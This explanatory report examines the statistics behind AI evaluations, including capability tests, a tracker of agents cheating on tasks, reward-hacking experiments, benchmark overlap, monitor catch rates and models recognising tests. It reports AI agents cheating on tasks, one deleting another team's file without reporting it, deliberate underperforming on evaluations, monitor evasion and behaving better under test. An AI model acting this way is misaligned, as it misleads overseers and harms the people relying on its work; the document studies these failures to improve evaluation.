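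It is harder to show that a model lacks an ability than to show that it has one. Thesis9 reports that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved the range with more time, more tokens or different prompts. If a model succeeds in 20% of attempts with the best prompt, ten attempts with that prompt have an 11% chance of missing the ability, but even ten thousand attempts with a prompt that never works will miss it. An evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous ability therefore also needs good coverage of the prompts, tools and budgets that could bring it out.

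Early results for GPT-6 Astra were strong enough that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level, so it strengthened its safeguards before completing the assessment and releasing the model. A developer that takes this cautious approach needs less evidence that an ability is absent, but may add safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary.

Some capability tests spread their cases over a range of difficulty. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges that use real systems, grouped by predicted difficulty. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the testers predicted difficulty in advance, they can treat it as a factor and see at what level each model's success rate drops. The overall 38% still depends on this set's mix of easy and hard challenges.

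### What 25 scenarios can show about cheating

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026. It includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal also describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

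The large differences are convincing because every model faced the same scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash's average cheating rate was 62 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's, which is possible only if it cheated more often in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios, so a few odd scenarios cannot explain the gap. The order of models with similar scores is much less certain. GPT-6.2 Sol's rate was 1.1%, and a single scenario could account for its difference from GPT-6.2 Astra.

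The rates are weaker evidence of how often these agents cheat at work. A model would score 8% if it cheated in 8% of the runs in every scenario, but also if it always cheated in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others. In the first case, another set of scenarios would probably give a similar rate. In the second, the rate depends on how common those two kinds of situation are. Even if the 25 scenarios were a random sample of agents' work, cheating in two of them would be compatible with cheating in anywhere from about 1% to 26% of situations. A developer needs the results for each scenario to tell the two cases apart.

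An evaluation can also miss problems when the average is low. If one work situation in 20 reliably led a model to cheat, a random sample of 25 would have a 28% chance of including none of them. The effective sample may also be smaller than 25, because the scenarios share 11 environments. If scenarios in the same environment have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect described earlier makes the 25 scenarios equivalent to about 15 independent ones.

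NIST's current voluntary guidance on evaluation statistics distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Under that distinction, the 0.8% describes only these 25 scenarios, and an estimate for similar scenarios must also include the variation between scenarios.

Gray Swan's researchers write the scenarios and keep them private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from judging the sample. Gray Swan could reduce this problem by publishing its factors and the number of scenarios at each level, which would reveal little about the individual scenarios.

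### Conditions that change the cheating rate

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how much a fixed condition can matter. It reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would count as acceptable, 33% cheated in the first round, before the team's shared record contained any work. Among those that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen only an empty record.

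A team's history is therefore an important factor for agents that work together. A cheating rate measured in agents that start with a clean record does not apply to agents that can read one another's past work. An evaluator can set this factor by giving each agent a prepared record, as Vaid did.

In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) changed only how the instructions explained one phrase. The task asked Astra to show its ability at chess on a computer that had a chess engine, and Astra used the engine in all 20 attempts. When Hoang added a file defining the model's "own ability" as its own knowledge and reasoning, Astra used the engine in none of five attempts. If the definition had made no difference, the chance of a split this complete would have been about 1 in 53,000.

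Hoang's result concerns the measured response as much as the factors. Under the original wording, a model's tools could reasonably count as part of its ability, which would permit it to use the engine. A grader who called that cheating would be measuring an ambiguity in the prompt. The AI Security Institute avoids some of this ambiguity by counting only behavior that goes outside a task's stated scope or breaks an explicit rule. It uses a language model to look for such behavior and treats its rates as lower bounds, since that monitor can miss cases. Gray Swan also counts agents that reach a goal in a way that undermines it, so the two organizations' rates are not comparable.

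### The evaluations beside defense requirements

The table compares three of these evaluations with what defense reviewers look for in a test plan. The comparison is by analogy, because the Pentagon's procedures for testing AI exclude generative models.

| Defense requirement | GPT-6 Astra system card | Zero Energy | Gray Swan's cheating test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the range of conditions in which the system must work | Difficult conversations from real use, plus a simulation of internal coding work | One simulated company network | 25 scenarios in 11 environments |
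| Name the factors and vary them deliberately | Includes type of harm, age group, familiar or new attacker, and number of attempts | Model varied, other conditions fixed | Model and scenario varied |
| Give a goal that explains the choice of cases | Measure progress where older models did badly | Find out whether a model can break into a hardened network unaided | Measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks |
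| Put enough trials in the right places | More than 54,000 tasks in the coding simulation | 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra, 11 completed for GPT-6 Astra | Five runs of each variant |
| State power or confidence where they make sense | 95% intervals for the fixed jailbreak prompts | Counts of successes, from which a reader can calculate a bound | An average over scenarios |

All three evaluations have a clear goal, which is the first thing DOT&E's reviewers check. They differ most from a defense plan in the first two rows. The Pentagon asks testers to define the range first and then place trials within it. In these evaluations, the range is mostly whatever the chosen cases include, so a reader cannot calculate what share of it the evaluator tested. The coding simulation is an exception because it draws its cases from one kind of real use.

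The third row accounts for some of the difference. Zero Energy's designers wanted evidence of an ability, and a test spread over many easy networks would have provided worse evidence. The lack of a declared range becomes a weakness when someone uses such a result to predict what will happen in public use. The AI Security Institute itself warns against this because the safeguards were off.

### How many different things benchmarks measure

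A developer might try to fill the gaps by running more benchmarks. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, estimated how much new information they add. The method starts with a table of scores, one row per model and one column per benchmark, and calculates the correlation between every two columns. It then summarizes the correlations as an effective number of independent directions:

d = k² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₖ²)

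Here k is the number of benchmarks and the λ values are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which show how much of the variation in scores lies along each independent direction. If no two benchmarks are correlated, d equals k. If all of them rank and space the models identically, d is 1. The formula is equivalent to

d = k / (1 + (k − 1)q)

where q is the average squared correlation between two different benchmarks. The table gives Wang's results for whole leaderboards and for the better half of the models on each.

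| Leaderboard | Benchmarks | Directions, all models | Directions, top half | Models in top half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM v2 | 6 | 1.88 | 2.86 | 229 |
| Extended Open LLM | 12 | 2.11 | 4.80 | 148 |
| LiveBench | 7 | 2.63 | 4.74 | 19 |

Among competitive models, 6 to 12 benchmarks measured about three to five independent directions. A broader set of 31 benchmarks, which included agent tasks and writing, measured 5.71 directions. By the second formula, the typical correlation in that set is about 0.38. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of benchmarks would measure only about seven directions, so adding more benchmarks of the same kind soon stops helping.

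The evidence is strongest for the 12-benchmark set, where the 95% interval runs from 4.15 to 5.20. The LiveBench figure is much weaker evidence because it comes from only 19 models. With so few models, scores on seven unrelated benchmarks would correlate by chance, and d would be about 5.3 instead of 7. The observed d of 4.74 is not far below 5.3.

Calculating d requires only the scores. To estimate how different two models with similar scores could be, Wang also assumes that each benchmark's score changes smoothly with small changes in capability and behaves roughly like a weighted sum of capabilities. The main bound further assumes that the capability profiles form convex shapes (shapes without dents). Wang expects safety and preference benchmarks, which the 12-benchmark set leaves out, to fit the weighted-sum assumption less well.

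Wang ran a simpler check that does not need those assumptions, splitting the 12 benchmarks at random into two groups of six, 500 times, and comparing the rankings. The top model differed in 92% of the splits. A leaderboard's winner can thus depend heavily on which benchmarks its organizers include, even though many benchmarks overlap.

None of this measures how well the tests cover use. Correlations show whether two tests separate models in the same way, but not how well the models do. Suppose ten versions of the document assistant take a test in English and the same test in Portuguese, and every version scores exactly 20 points lower in Portuguese. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so d is 1 and the Portuguese test looks redundant, even though it is the only evidence of the 20-point weakness.

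Conversely, adding a chess test and a poetry test to the developer's suite might raise d without showing how the assistant handles a badly scanned contract. The value of d also depends on which models are tested. When Wang left out the weaker half of the models, d for the same 12 benchmarks rose from 2.11 to 4.80. Part of that rise comes from the selection itself, because models with similar averages differ less in the general ability that makes scores rise and fall together.

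Wang's estimate is still useful to someone reading a system card, because a dozen benchmark scores may contain four or five scores' worth of information about how models differ. A long list of benchmarks is therefore poor evidence of broad coverage.

### Short release cycles and worn-out tests

Evaluators have little time to build broad tests. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026, the Sol and Luna update on October 7, and the GPT-6.2 card on November 17, a span of 75 days. The Zero Energy test took twice that long to build, and models solved it the first time the institute used it.

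Tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI introduced its difficult production cases because models had nearly reached the maximum score on earlier safety tests. For the same reason, it dropped two older tests of prompt injection, in which text from a web page or document is meant to redirect an agent. Hard cases make sense if the goal is to see whether the next model is better, but each replacement moves the test further from ordinary use.

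Replacing test cases can also make it hard to tell why a score fell. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, and 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The score may have fallen because the model could not have seen the new flaws in training, or because the new flaws are more difficult. An evaluator could separate these explanations with a two-by-two factorial design that tests old and new flaws at two matched levels of difficulty.

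Lack of time is a good reason to run a small test, but a weaker reason not to state the range of conditions it covers. Listing the factors and recording which levels the test holds fixed takes far less work than building a new network, and evaluators can reuse the list for the next model. The institute's account of Zero Energy already contains most of the information for such a list.

### Tests built from real traffic

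In their work on simulated deployment, Williams and colleagues also write that most evaluations have too little coverage, do not represent real use, and are easy for a model to recognize as tests. Replaying real conversations addresses all three problems to some degree. Common combinations appear in the sample as often as they do in real use, so the evaluator does not have to guess the usage weights.

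The sample still excludes some users, because OpenAI used only ChatGPT conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models. In experimental design terms, user permission is a factor held at one level. Users who refuse may ask about different things. If people with sensitive questions refuse more often, for example, the sample will give sensitive topics too little weight.

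For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI extended the method from chat to agents and simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding tool. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks came from internal work, so the comparison avoids the bias of a benchmark built from either model's known failures. However, it covers only coding at OpenAI, and outside customers may use Codex differently.

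The flags also depend on the monitor. In the same card, OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. OpenAI's concerns about monitoring come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitor. Suppose, for illustration, that the monitor catches 80% of bad behavior in Sol but only 60% in Astra, and false alarms are negligible. Half as many flags would then mean that Astra misbehaves two thirds as often as Sol. As with a model judge, the evaluator needs hand-checked runs from both models, including runs without flags, to estimate the monitor's real catch rates.

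### When a model recognizes the test

If a model behaves better when it believes it is being tested, no choice of topics or languages can solve the problem. Whether the model believes this is itself a factor in the experimental design. In real use, the factor is nearly always at the level "no", but in an evaluation the tester usually cannot set it directly.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases it recognizes as tests and 5% of cases it does not. If it recognizes 60% of the cases in an evaluation, the measured rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.6%, about half the 5% rate in use.

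The evaluator could read the chain of thought and set aside the cases in which the model mentions a test. OpenAI looks for similar reasoning, which it calls verbalized metagaming, where the model writes about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. This method misses tests that the model recognizes but doesn't mention. If the model in the example mentions only half of the tests it recognizes, the misbehavior rate in the remaining cases is 3.3%, still well below 5%. The cases a model recognizes as tests are also likely to be more artificial, so they may differ from the others in other ways.

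An evaluator learns more by preparing each task in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one with realistic file names, dates and messages, and assigning them at random. Any difference in behavior is then an effect of those signs, although the realistic version may still contain clues that the evaluator overlooked. If behavior does differ, the evaluator should not use the average rate across the two versions to predict behavior in real use.

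A model that recognizes it is being evaluated does not always behave better. Hoang's prompt told Astra that it was in an evaluation of its chess ability, and Astra still used the engine every time. A model may also have a reason to do worse. In tests that pushed Astra to evade monitoring, OpenAI found that it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. This is a particular problem for capability tests, because a low score doesn't show whether the model lacks an ability or is hiding it.

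Replayed traffic removes many of the usual signs that a model is being tested. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the model doesn't recognize the test, since everything it reads before answering comes from a real conversation. This is easier in chat than in agent work, where the evaluator has to imitate the files, websites and programs the agent uses, and any of these may behave differently from the real ones. OpenAI revised the Astra card six days after publishing it to stress that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider such a result together with the evidence on test recognition.
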